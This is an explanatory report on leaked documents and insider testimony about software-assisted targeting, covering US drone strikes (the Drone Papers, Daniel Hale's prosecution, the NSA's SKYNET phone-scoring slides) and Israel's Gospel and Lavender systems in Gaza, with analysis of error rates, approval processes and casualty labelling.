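# Insider testimony about algorithmic targeting in US drone strikes and the Gaza war

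## How a strike is decided, and where software and witnesses come in

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to help find, rank or locate the people and buildings that an armed force may attack. Public discussion of it mostly concerns US drone strikes in countries such as Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, and Israel's bombing of Gaza in the war that began in October 2023. Neither government has published much about how its software works. Most of the detail comes from insiders who leaked documents or spoke to journalists, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject some of their central claims. How much each insider could have seen depends on where in the process they worked.

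### The steps of a kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* describes the six steps US forces use in everyday terms: a force finds the target, fixes its coordinates, tracks its movement, chooses a weapon and something to launch it from, strikes, and assesses the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, gives the official version. Staff prepare some targets in advance, but others come up during the day's operations, and staff must then go through the same steps quickly. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew may carry out most of the steps themselves, with a much shorter approval process.

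In an official account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe a similar division of labour, in which an intelligence analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

Finding a target begins with a search through intelligence. Some of it comes from satellite images, informants or captured papers, and some is signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and the location of phones and other devices. Signals intelligence includes metadata, which is data about a call or message (who, when, where), not its content. Computers handle metadata well because they can store millions of records and find links between them, such as the same phone at two addresses or two phones that always travel together. Analysts at this stage can in principle open the raw material,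 and they are probably the last people in the chain who see much of it.

Software can also give each person or object a score or a label. A program that learns to do this from examples is called a classifier. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as a suspect. In an invented town of 10,000 adults, 200 belong to an armed group. A classifier scores everyone from 0 to 100, and it gives 72 to a shopkeeper who shares a chat group with a known member and has changed phones twice this year. With the threshold at 80, the program flags 150 members and 30 non-members, and the shopkeeper is not among them. Officers who want more targets lower the threshold to 70. The program now flags 180 members and 320 non-members, including the shopkeeper, whose score is still 72.

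Those 320 people are false positives, meaning the classifier wrongly marked them as targets. They make up only about 3 per cent of the town's 9,800 non-members, but they outnumber the members on the list because the town has far more non-members than members. The true membership is known in this invented town, but a real army has to estimate its error rate by checking a sample of names against other evidence. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of the evidence.

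The training examples are another source of error. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that starts from people the army already suspects and looks for others who resemble them. Such a tool has labelled examples only of suspects. Everyone else is unlabelled, not confirmed as civilian, and if the original suspicions were too broad, the program will reproduce them.

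Next, somebody has to confirm the target's identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this positive identification and place it in the "fix" step. The methods they list, such as visual recognition and friend-or-foe electronics, suit tanks and aircraft better than a man in an apartment. Identifying him is likely to depend on a series of inferences that a phone is his, that he is the person in the file, and that the person in the file belongs to the group. Software can supply each inference, and an analyst can check each one against the sources. People later in the process usually work from less information. Under the US manual, for example, staff condense each target's long electronic folder into a short brief for the planners.

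Locating the target may overlap with confirming his identity. Software can follow a phone and alert an operator when the phone reaches a chosen place, as the Israeli tool Where's Daddy? reportedly does when a marked person enters his home. The operator sees the phone's location on a map. Human Rights Watch objects that neither cell-tower triangulation nor GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precise attack, and that people in war zones often change phones or numbers.

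Planners also estimate expected civilian deaths, which the Israeli army calls NAZA, a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. (NAZA is also the title of a 2026 documentary, discussed in The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' film at Venice Festival exposes the IDF's struggle*.) US planners must estimate collateral damage for each weapon they might use on a target. Software can combine the weapon's effects with data on buildings and on how many people are likely to be there. In October 2023, Israeli officers showed journalists a live map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone data to colour each block by how many of its residents had left. Human Rights Watch warns that if the phone data is wrong, a commander may conclude that a full neighbourhood is nearly empty. Anyone who reads the estimate later may see a single number, with no indication of how old or uncertain the data was.

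Legal review focuses on proportionality, the rule that the harm expected to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In the US system a military lawyer advises and the commander decides. The lawyer's advice depends heavily on facts that others supply, including the identification of the target and the estimate of civilian harm. Governments can also add policy tests to the legal ones. According to *The Assassination Complex*, a book on the US drone programme, the White House announced in May 2013 that outside areas of active hostilities it would strike only people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

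Strikes are approved at different levels. In the US process for planned strikes, a commander receives a ranked list of targets and may approve, reject or change it. For Somalia and Yemen, the Drone Papers, a set of US military documents leaked in 2015, suggest that target selection went up to the president. Jurecic (2015) adds in *What The Intercept Found in “The Drone Papers”* that the president did not control individual strikes in the moment. The IDF say that their commanders assess each strike individually and may not approve strikes by category.

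The crew then receive an order and a target. Under US rules, identification continues during the engagement, and the crew must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one. The first assessment after the strike covers whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and later assessments cover effectiveness and civilian harm. Software can help compare images and update databases from the reports. But a strike that destroys the intended building and kills the wrong man would pass the first assessment, and the mistaken identification stays in the records as a success unless somebody finds out who died.

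### Software that recommends

The IDF acknowledges the two tools that have drawn most of the attention in Gaza. The Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and structures as targets, and Lavender, which the army calls a database, reportedly scores people. Although other details are disputed, both are decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work of such systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (where enemy troops may move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One system may do any or all of these.

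An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, so a false positive can kill directly. In a decision-support system, the same error kills only if a person accepts it and acts on it, which makes that person's ability to challenge the output very important. Blanchard and Bruun worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which can reduce the human to a passive approver. They also point out that a system that ranks targets affects which ones a person looks at, an influence that is harder to notice. Even a reviewer who carefully examines every name on a list doesn't learn from this how the list was made.

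Both militaries officially agree that software should not replace the analyst. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class targeting automation as decision support and warn staff against relying on it for expertise. For example, weather data that passes automatically between machines can reach a planner who doesn't know how reliable it is or whether a forecaster has checked it. The IDF state that neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor a person's presence in Lavender can be the sole basis for identifying a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay that tries to reconcile the IDF's account with its critics', places the problem after the software's initial screening. Analysts still have to assess the data gathered about a person, and if they don't, the separate team that carries out the strike may have no way of knowing.

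### Deciding and coming to know

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a strike before it goes ahead. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* contrasts this with a human "on" the loop, who supervises a weapon that can run by itself and who may step in to stop it.

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, though officials often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the phrase appears nowhere in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which his own office rewrote in 2023. The Pentagon instead asks that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz thinks the loop language is misleading because it suggests constant supervision, which even many ordinary weapons lack. In his hypothetical example, a commander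 authorises the use of force and an operator launches a missile with a computer-vision seeker, which then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. He considers both the authorisation and the launch to be exercises of human judgment.

In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security considers it unclear how the directive, which was written for weapons, would apply to AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders.

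This debate is about the decision to strike, but a person in the loop also learns things, and can decide while knowing little about the target. Horowitz's commander and operator have both made a decision without seeing the particular aircraft that the missile will hit. An officer who glances at a name and approves it has also made a decision, but what the officer knows afterwards depends on what the screen showed and whether there was time to open the file. The officer still has that knowledge after the decision, and can report it to a superior, give evidence about it to an inquiry, or describe it to a journalist three years later.

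People can also know about a strike without deciding it, and the insiders behind the public record had different kinds of access. A reviewer checks or approves targets. For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets, and those who checked its output were reviewers. Reviewers can describe the instructions they received, how long they spent on each name and what information they had. They may know a system's error rate only because somebody told them.

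Addady (2015), in *Details of US drone program revealed by new leaker*, reported that the Drone Papers came from an anonymous inside source. The papers were slide decks and a watchlist, which anyone with the right clearance could have copied without helping to decide or carry out the strikes they describe. Such documents record figures and procedures that no witness would remember exactly, but a slide showing how approval is supposed to work is weak evidence of how it worked in practice.

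A builder designs or maintains the system, and so may know what data went into it, who chose the training examples and how it performed in tests. Builders may never have seen a strike. In *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, Rachel Szor, co-director of *NAZA*, told Bahr (2026) that people who "designed and operated" the systems speak in the film. Other technical detail became public without a leak, through the Unit 8200 talk and a book by the unit's commander. One person can hold more than one of these roles over a career.

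### Main disclosures, 2014 to 2026

- **February 2014:** The Intercept, a US news site, reports from a former drone operator and leaked files that US forces locate targets through phone metadata.
- **May 2015:** The Intercept publishes National Security Agency slides on SKYNET, a program that scored phone users in Pakistan.
- **October 2015:** The Intercept publishes the Drone Papers, which Jurecic describes as three slide decks and a "geolocation watchlist".
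- **2021:** The commander of Unit 8200 proposes a machine for generating targets in a book under a pen name, as Abraham later confirms.
- **July 2021:** A US court sentences Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents on drone warfare.
- **February 2023:** Unit 8200's head of AI gives the talk that Human Rights Watch later analyse.
- **November 2023:** +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call report on the Gospel, four months before their Lavender report by Common Dreams' count.
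- **April 2024:** The same two outlets publish the six officers' accounts of Lavender and Where's Daddy?
- **May 2024:** Human Rights Watch find apparent operational data in the source code of an Israeli army website.
- **June 2024:** The IDF publish their official account of the Gospel and Lavender.
- **March 2025:** The Guardian reports, in an article that Blanchard and Bruun cite, that the Israeli army is building a ChatGPT-like tool from Palestinian surveillance data.
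- **September 2026:** *NAZA*, with testimony from 24 Israeli military insiders, premieres in Venice, as Bahr reports.

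## The leaked documents on US drone strikes

Daniel Hale, a signals intelligence analyst in the US Air Force, deployed to Afghanistan in August 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-airman sentenced to 45 months for leaking top secret drone info*, his job was to locate targets for drone strikes and track phone signals linked to people US forces believed were enemy fighters. He received an honourable discharge less than a year later and also worked as an intelligence contractor. After leaving the Air Force, feeling guilty about his part in the strikes, he gave classified documents to a journalist he had met before.

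In October 2015 The Intercept published the four documents known as the Drone Papers. The source had approached one of its reporters, Jeremy Scahill, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Drone Papers*. The Intercept kept the source anonymous and described him as a member of the intelligence community who had worked on the kinds of operations shown in the slides. It has not confirmed that he was Hale. In 2021 The Intercept reported that government filings in Hale's case strongly implied that it had received his documents, but its editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, declined to comment on sources. Attributing the source's quoted remarks to Hale is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

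Hale's known work for the Air Force was in Afghanistan, which one of the documents covers. Two others concern Yemen and Somalia, and he probably knew those campaigns only from files he was cleared to read, with no role in decisions. The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment when the documents came out. Hale's later prosecution is good evidence that the documents are genuine.

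### From intelligence file to presidential approval

The two documents on Yemen and Somalia are versions of one Pentagon study. The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015) is a 43-page slide deck from February 2013, and The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015) is a 12-page summary from that May. Both cover Task Force 48-4, a unit of the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) that hunted suspected terrorists in both countries. The study team interviewed the unit's staff between July and October 2012 and collected data on operations from January 2011 to June 2012.

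A slide in the summary divides approval into two steps. In the first, the task force's intelligence staff worked with other agencies to build a case against one person. They condensed the case into a "baseball card", a short profile of the suspect, and sent it upwards with an operational plan. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* traces the card's path through the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense to the senior committees of the National Security Council, and then to the president.

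If the president approved the target, the task force had 60 days to strike. It still needed "near certainty" that the person was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them, and a low estimate of collateral damage. The regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA station chief and the host government all had to agree, and an objection from any of them was supposed to stop the strike.

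In practice, the process was looser, at least in dealings with host governments. Somalia's security minister told The Intercept that US officials sometimes gave notice before an operation and sometimes during it. A former senior Yemeni official said that US officials almost never coordinated strikes with Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's president when the study period began.

Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* compares the baseball card to an executive summary at the end of a long process. Senior officials could ask for more, but they generally assumed that earlier vetting had removed the doubtful names. A mistake in the original file, such as a phone number attributed to the wrong man, could therefore pass several levels of review without anyone re-examining the evidence.

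The February deck includes figures on how long approval took. The team could measure 24 plans that the task force had submitted, of which officials had approved ten, rejected four and were still considering ten. The ten approved plans, a small sample, took 79 days on average. More than half took 36 days or less, but one took 274. Without that plan, the average falls to 58 days, the figure The Intercept used in its overview. According to the deck, including the plans still under consideration would double or triple the times.

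According to the files, US intelligence had spent an average of six years developing a target before approval, and the task force then took another 8.3 months on average to kill or capture the person. Since each authorisation lasted 60 days, officials presumably renewed many of them. A former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the intelligence case whenever an authorisation expired. The reporters suggest that this could create pressure to strike before the authorisation ran out.

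Readers drew opposite conclusions from these delays. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a two-month approval means treating a person as always targetable, whatever he is doing, and that this stretches the idea of an imminent threat. The lawyer Adam Klein, whom Jurecic quotes, found it "reassuring" that each case went through a deliberate and individual process. Jurecic was less reassured, though she agreed that officials did not seem to make these decisions hastily. Both sides may be right, because even a careful decision can rest on facts that are out of date two months later.

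The standards in the study were also weaker than those the White House announced in May 2013. The White House promised near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, but the slides require "near certainty" only that the target is present, along with a "low" estimate of collateral damage. Their only explicit criterion for choosing someone is that he threatens US interests or personnel. The differences may reflect older rules, since the team's data on operations end in 2012. A National Security Council spokesperson would not explain them.

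Not every American strike in the region followed this route. The CIA ran a parallel drone campaign, reportedly with its own kill list and rules. Officials said in 2012 that President Obama had also approved strikes in Yemen on unknown people whose behaviour looked suspicious. The study mentions such strikes only in passing. It counts 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia in June 2012, but these are names awaiting action, so the figures don't show how many people died.

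### What the military lost by killing suspects

US special forces think of their work as a cycle in which they find, fix and finish a target, then exploit and analyse what they have collected. "Finish" means kill or capture. The last two stages depend on prisoners, papers, laptops and phones, which lead to the next target. In Iraq in 2007, captured material and interrogations supplied most of the names, phone numbers and locations in the target files, and US forces often acted on them within days.

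In the region covering Yemen and Somalia, three quarters of operations ended in a killing. The study team concluded that these killings "significantly" reduced the available intelligence and recommended more captures with the help of local forces. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* calls killings intelligence dead ends, because there was usually nobody on the ground afterwards to search a house or question a witness. General Joseph Votel, then head of Special Operations Command, said publicly in July 2015 that his forces learned much more from capturing someone than from killing him.

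Analysts made up for the missing material with signals intelligence. It accounted for 57 per cent of the references in the baseball cards, and much of it came from foreign governments. Human sources, mainly CIA informants, provided almost all the rest. Signals intelligence also supplied about two thirds of the initial leads that the task force used to find its main targets.

The military received only 160 mobile phone reports a month in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with about 8,900 in Afghanistan. The Intercept calls this a double bind, in which killing made the task force more dependent on an already poor source of intelligence. Relying on foreign partners was also risky. In 2011 US officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not told them he was at a gathering of al Qaeda figures. The Yemeni government disputed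 this.

Aircraft could not fill the gaps, partly because they spent about half their flying time in transit. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the US base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The task force also gathered several aircraft over one person before a strike, so it stopped watching others. Staff called these interruptions in surveillance "blinks". After a blink, they might have to start searching for the person again. Jurecic put blinks near the top of her list of findings because they contradict the popular image of drones as all-seeing.

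The Pentagon study was meant to guide spending on surveillance, and it came from a task force that key lawmakers regarded as an advocate for more surveillance aircraft. At the time, the military was also competing with the CIA for control of the drone programme. The task force had more reason to stress shortages of aircraft and sensors than to ask whether those shortages had led anyone to kill the wrong person. The slides record failed missions, lost identifications and bad weather, but they contain no count of civilian deaths and no example of a mistaken killing.

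The anonymous source gave The Intercept details that the study left out. He said he had encountered "countless" cases of faulty intelligence, and that analysts often attributed phone numbers or email addresses to the wrong people. Sometimes, he said, they learned months or years later that a supposedly important target's phone had belonged to the man's mother. The slides list positive identification as a critical weakness, which is consistent with his account. But neither the slides nor one source who gave no figures can establish how common such errors were.

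The geolocation document is a short example of the data the source had in mind. It shows how a watchlist appeared on the screens of people running drone operations, with the codes of SIM cards and handsets beside the individuals believed to use them. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* explains that crews used "touchdown" to mean neutralising the target's phone and "jackpot" to mean killing the intended person.

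### Operation Haymaker

The remaining deck covers Operation Haymaker, a campaign against al Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan. There US forces had informants on the ground and far more signals intelligence than in Yemen or Somalia. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reproduces a table that compares raids with airstrikes during the busiest five months, from May to September 2012.

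| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots (intended targets) | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate given on the slide | 48% | 70% |

The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions. An airstrike that killed its target and nine other people would therefore score the same as one that killed only the target. By this measure airstrikes did better than raids, although the raids produced 61 prisoners and only two deaths.

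The Intercept's best-known figure, that nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets, comes from the airstrike column. The table doesn't make clear whether the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots. If they do, 136 of the 155 were other people, or 88 per cent. If they don't, the share is 155 of 174, or 89 per cent.

Over the whole period from January 2012 to February 2013, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots. The Intercept gives 35 once as a maximum and once as a minimum. If the total includes the jackpots, about 84 per cent of the dead were not the intended targets, a slightly smaller share than in the five busy months.

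The campaign's own staff rated the damage to al Qaeda's leadership in the area as "marginal" on one slide, and noted on another that airstrikes had killed about one al Qaeda target a year. Many of the other targets belonged to local armed groups. One chart shows a man named Haji Matin only as a militant linked to a target. The Intercept reported that Matin, a timber trader, had become an insurgent after a business rival falsely denounced him to the Americans, who bombed his home and killed several of his relatives.

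### How the military labelled the dead

The slides label the dead in Haymaker's airstrikes EKIA ("enemy killed in action"). The Intercept's glossary defines the term as a label for people killed when a strike misses its target, but the documents use it more widely. The deck also contains pictures of 30 men, most of them named, and 24 of the pictures are stamped EKIA.

A strike on Qari Munib shows how the label worked. On 30 October 2012 officers requested permission to kill Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander. The request set several conditions, including a match with signals intelligence, a lock by a video camera and visual identification within 24 hours of the strike. It also marked confidence between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten.

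Within a week, US forces picked up a signal from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. A drone filmed a man in a robe and white cap, analysts matched the image to the signal, and the crew fired after a positive identification. The report that followed counted the dead man as an enemy killed in action while confirmation of a "jackpot", meaning that he was Munib, was still pending.

They may have been wrong about him. Five days after the drone strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the previous day. The Intercept could not establish whether NATO gave a misleading account of the drone strike, or whether the drone killed somebody else and a later operation killed Munib.

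The account of the rule behind the label comes mainly from the source, who said that the military recorded a dead man of fighting age as an enemy unless evidence showed that he was not an unlawful combatant. The slides show the label and the totals, but The Intercept found little in them about whether the deaths were legitimate. The source's account has some outside support, since Jurecic points out that the New York Times reported a similar practice in 2012. The newspaper wrote that the government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless proven otherwise.

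This rule makes a low civilian count hard to interpret. In remote valleys, few people could prove to the US military that a dead man was innocent, and someone whose death was never investigated was counted the same way as someone found guilty. The only explicit mention of civilian casualties in the Drone Papers is a slide on another task force, which carried out more than 2,000 missions across Afghanistan in a year and recorded 14 civilian casualty "events". The source, who had read reports written after such missions, called the number "highly suspect" and said the true one was much higher, but he gave no figure of his own.

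### Jurecic's objection

Jurecic accepted the numbers but thought The Intercept had misread them. Haymaker's strikes targeted particular people, and somebody killed beside a Taliban commander may well have been an unidentified Taliban fighter. In her example of a strike on a target's convoy, The Intercept would count the other men in the vehicles as unintended deaths, but they could be lawful targets. The figure "nine in ten were not the intended target" does not distinguish unidentified combatants from civilians.

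She is right about what the figure can show. Even Hale blurred the distinction between people who weren't the target and people who were innocent when he told the court in 2021 that sometimes nine in ten of those killed are innocent. The Haymaker table doesn't record whether the dead were innocent. But her own reading depends on an assumption about the people near a target, which the table can't test either. The source objected to this assumption. He considered firing into a group "an even greater leap of faith", because it often means treating physical closeness as evidence. He also thought the unintended dead in Haymaker were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys than women and children.

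Jurecic's argument is stronger for a strike on a convoy in open country than for one on a house where a wanted man sleeps, since his relatives or neighbours may be there too. Settling the matter would require the names of the dead and interviews about them in the villages. The table supports the narrower claim that US forces killed far more people than they had individually selected, and recorded the dead as enemies.

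Jurecic also notes that crews in Yemen and Somalia repeatedly held fire because they could not establish or keep a positive identification. This is evidence that the identification requirement had some effect, at least in those two countries. She concludes that the papers contain little new information and will probably confirm whatever readers already believe. That seems too dismissive of the approval times and the table of airstrikes, although she is right that much of the outline was already public.

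### Data and human judgement

The Drone Papers are sometimes read as an early chapter in the story of AI targeting, but the process they document was one in which people chose the targets. Machines intercepted calls, located phones and stored records. Analysts decided what the records meant, wrote the baseball cards and nominated the suspects. Officials from the regional command to the White House then approved or rejected them. (SKYNET, the program that scored phone users in Pakistan, comes from a different set of documents.)

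The pursuit of Bilal el-Berjawi shows how much the work relied on interpretation. Intelligence agencies had watched Berjawi for years, and the British government stripped him of his citizenship. He became a case study in the Pentagon deck under the code name Objective Peckham. A strike in June 2011 failed because of an aircraft malfunction and problems with command and approval. In January 2012 the task force located him again, travelling by vehicle, but did not strike.

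Nine days later, just before four in the morning, surveillance staff saw a white SUV enter an area in Somalia linked to Berjawi. An hour later they noticed an adult with heavy strides and a slight limp. They began following a vehicle shortly after eight, obtained a signals match at 10:39 and killed him later that day. Electronic equipment produced the match, but somebody had to decide that the limp was Berjawi's and that the match was good enough.

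Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who worked on operations in Yemen, told The Intercept that the process had "humans along the whole link". He meant this as reassurance, and he stressed how many lawyers and reviews were involved for the most important targets. The source described the same process as layers of fallible interpretation on top of intercepted data. He thought the machines' power encouraged people to trust them too much. This worry is close to automation bias, though here the machine's output was a phone's location and not a recommendation to kill.

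All these people were also potential witnesses. Task force staff explained the approval process to the study team, and others compiled the Haymaker counts. The source described how analysts talked about their targets, which no slide recorded. He said they often stopped using a person's name and referred to him only by his "selector", the phone number or other identifier they used to track him.

### The prosecution of Daniel Hale

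Hale was indicted by a grand jury and arrested in 2019 on charges of disclosing national defence information and stealing government property. Besides the drone documents, prosecutors linked him to the release of the government's rulebook for terrorist watchlists, which was kept secret although it was not formally classified. It allowed officials to categorise someone as a known or suspected terrorist without proving that the person had done anything wrong. That person could then be banned from flying or detained at a border, with no right to challenge the decision.

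According to Reed, the rulebook's publication led to dozens of legal actions and important court victories. It may therefore have had clearer practical effects than the drone slides, which were about people who were mostly dead or far from an American court. *The Assassination Complex*, the book version of The Intercept's series, includes an anonymous chapter titled "Why I Leaked the Watchlist Documents".

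In March 2021 Hale pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act doesn't allow defendants to argue that they leaked information in the public interest, so his motives could affect the length of the sentence but not the verdict. He explained his motives in an 11-page handwritten letter to the judge, Liam O'Grady. The Sparrow Project's *Sentenced to 45 Months in Federal Prison* (2021) summarises his stated purpose as stopping the cycle of violence that US killings perpetuated.

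Hale also wrote about his own part in the strikes. He described the horror of watching videos of Afghan civilians who had died partly because of his work tracking them down, and said he questioned the justification for his actions every day. His account of Afghanistan drew on his experience of locating people and seeing what followed, not just on files he had copied, although he depended on others for the intelligence about who those people were.

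Prosecutors portrayed him as a self-important man who wanted to impress journalists, and compared his moral argument to that of a heroin dealer who claims to be helping society. They also argued, relying partly on secret evidence, that he had endangered Americans, because his documents had turned up in an online compilation meant to help Islamic State fighters avoid detection. Harry Cooper, a former senior CIA official who reviewed the documents for the defence, swore that their release had posed no substantial risk to national security. The prosecutor Gordon Kromberg replied that nobody could know whether adversaries had used the information or would do so later. That uncertainty is a weak basis for claiming serious harm, though it doesn't rule it out.

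On 27 July 2021 O'Grady sentenced Hale, then 33, to 45 months in prison. Hale's lawyers had asked for 12 to 18 months. The Intercept reported that prosecutors had asked for the 11-year maximum, while the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution* gives their request as nine years. The committee, which had filed a brief arguing that courts should treat journalists' sources differently from spies, ranked the sentence as the fourth longest in an Espionage Act leak case.

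O'Grady cited the need to deter other leakers. He told Hale that the case was not about Hale's public criticism of drone strikes, and that Hale could have blown the whistle without taking the files. It is unclear how much Hale could lawfully have said. When The Intercept asked about Haymaker in 2015, the special operations command in Afghanistan refused to answer because the campaign was still classified.

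The public would also have had less to check if the source had only spoken and not leaked documents. The source's claim that civilian casualties were much higher than the official count seems to be the kind of testimony O'Grady had in mind, and nobody outside the military can test it. But the leaked table of airstrikes let Jurecic examine the same numbers as The Intercept and dispute what they meant.

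The judge dismissed the four remaining charges with prejudice, meaning prosecutors cannot file them again. Hale's 45-month sentence would have ended in April 2025 if counted from the day he was sentenced.

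## Phone data as a guide to targets: the SKYNET slides and drone crews' accounts

In the Drone Papers, people picked the suspects using data from machines. The clearest US evidence of software helping to pick suspects comes from another leak. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. In May 2015 The Intercept published two slide decks from it about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al Qaeda couriers. Nobody has reported that Snowden worked on SKYNET, and none of the people who built it have publicly explained their slides.

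### How SKYNET scored phones

The main deck, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces, dates from June 2012. It describes an attempt to find phones that "behave similarly" to a handful used by couriers for al Qaeda's senior leaders. A courier was valuable because he could lead to the people he served. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by using calling patterns to track a courier.

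Analysts often expand a search by call chaining, which means following the numbers a known phone has called. The courier search instead looked for people who used their phones in ways similar to known couriers, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted a suspect.

The analysts began with about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used metadata to describe each phone by 80 features of its user's routine, contacts and travel. One measure of travel was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers than for typical Pakistanis.

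The analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM card identities as examples of couriers. They used 100,000 random Pakistani phones as examples of everyone else, assuming that none belonged to a courier. To test a method, they hid one of the seven courier phones, trained the program on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one. They repeated this for each of the seven.

Their first method averaged the known couriers into one profile and scored every phone by its closeness to that profile. At a threshold that caught half the couriers, it also flagged at least 20 per cent of ordinary phones. They then tried a random forest, a classifier that scores each phone by combining the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of questions about their features. At a threshold that again caught half the couriers, the random forest flagged only 0.18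 per cent of ordinary phones.

Because they had only seven examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers in them that had "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training examples reduced the false positive rate to 0.008 per cent. But the numbers did not belong to confirmed couriers, and the analysts had chosen them partly for their travel patterns, so the classifier was partly learning which journeys analysts already considered suspicious.

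Another measure in the same table got slightly worse. The analysts averaged the inverse of each hidden courier's rank, so a courier ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked tenth as 1/10. This average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 after they added the extra numbers.

The Intercept released a second deck the same day, also titled *SKYNET* (2015), which covers the wider program. It includes the courier classifier alongside other tools that searched call records from major Pakistani phone companies for behaviour such as receiving calls but never making them, swapping SIM cards often, or switching the phone off frequently. Analysts could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and whether a "sidekick" had made the same trip.

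One slide in this deck calls for a "human in the loop" to analyse the travel reports, "add value" and prioritise. The phrase has a weaker meaning here than in debates about weapons, because this person decided which phones deserved more attention and the slide doesn't mention approving a strike.

### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

Even a low false positive rate produces many false positives here, because it applies to almost everyone in the search. Among 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag about 99,000, and a rate of 0.008 per cent about 4,400. The analysts did not estimate how many couriers there were. If 2,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is probably generous since the NSA could supply only seven examples, a threshold that missed half of them would find 1,000.

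| False positive rate | Phones wrongly marked | Couriers found | Share of marked phones that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1,000 | 19% |

Even at the better rate, about four in five marked phones would belong to someone who was not a courier. If there were 200 real couriers, only about 2 per cent of the marked phones would belong to one.

These figures are rough. A person can carry several SIM cards, so 99,000 phones would probably mean fewer than 99,000 people. The analysts also counted every random phone as innocent, although with 2,000 couriers in the country, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include three or four of theirs. Some apparent mistakes would therefore be correct matches, and allowing for this raises the 19 per cent to about 23 per cent.

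The calculation also assumes that the NSA marked every phone above the threshold, but the slides don't show that it did. The analysts used the threshold to compare methods. When they ran the classifier on all 55 million phones, they looked at the highest scores, where a larger share of the marks should be correct. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign they were "on the right track", though they called their results preliminary.

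This is a real improvement on chance, but the people under surveillance weren't necessarily couriers. The Intercept (2015) reported alongside the slides that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travelled a lot for some other reason.

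### The journalist near the top

The deck's main example of a successful match was a journalist. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide doesn't give the phone's rank among all 55 million. It shows Zaidan's photograph and a terrorist watchlist number, and describes him as a member of both al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

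Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received some of his taped messages, so his work gave him reason to go where a courier would go and call some of the same people. He later told The Intercept (2015) that it was "absolutely immoral and unethical" to monitor and bug journalists.

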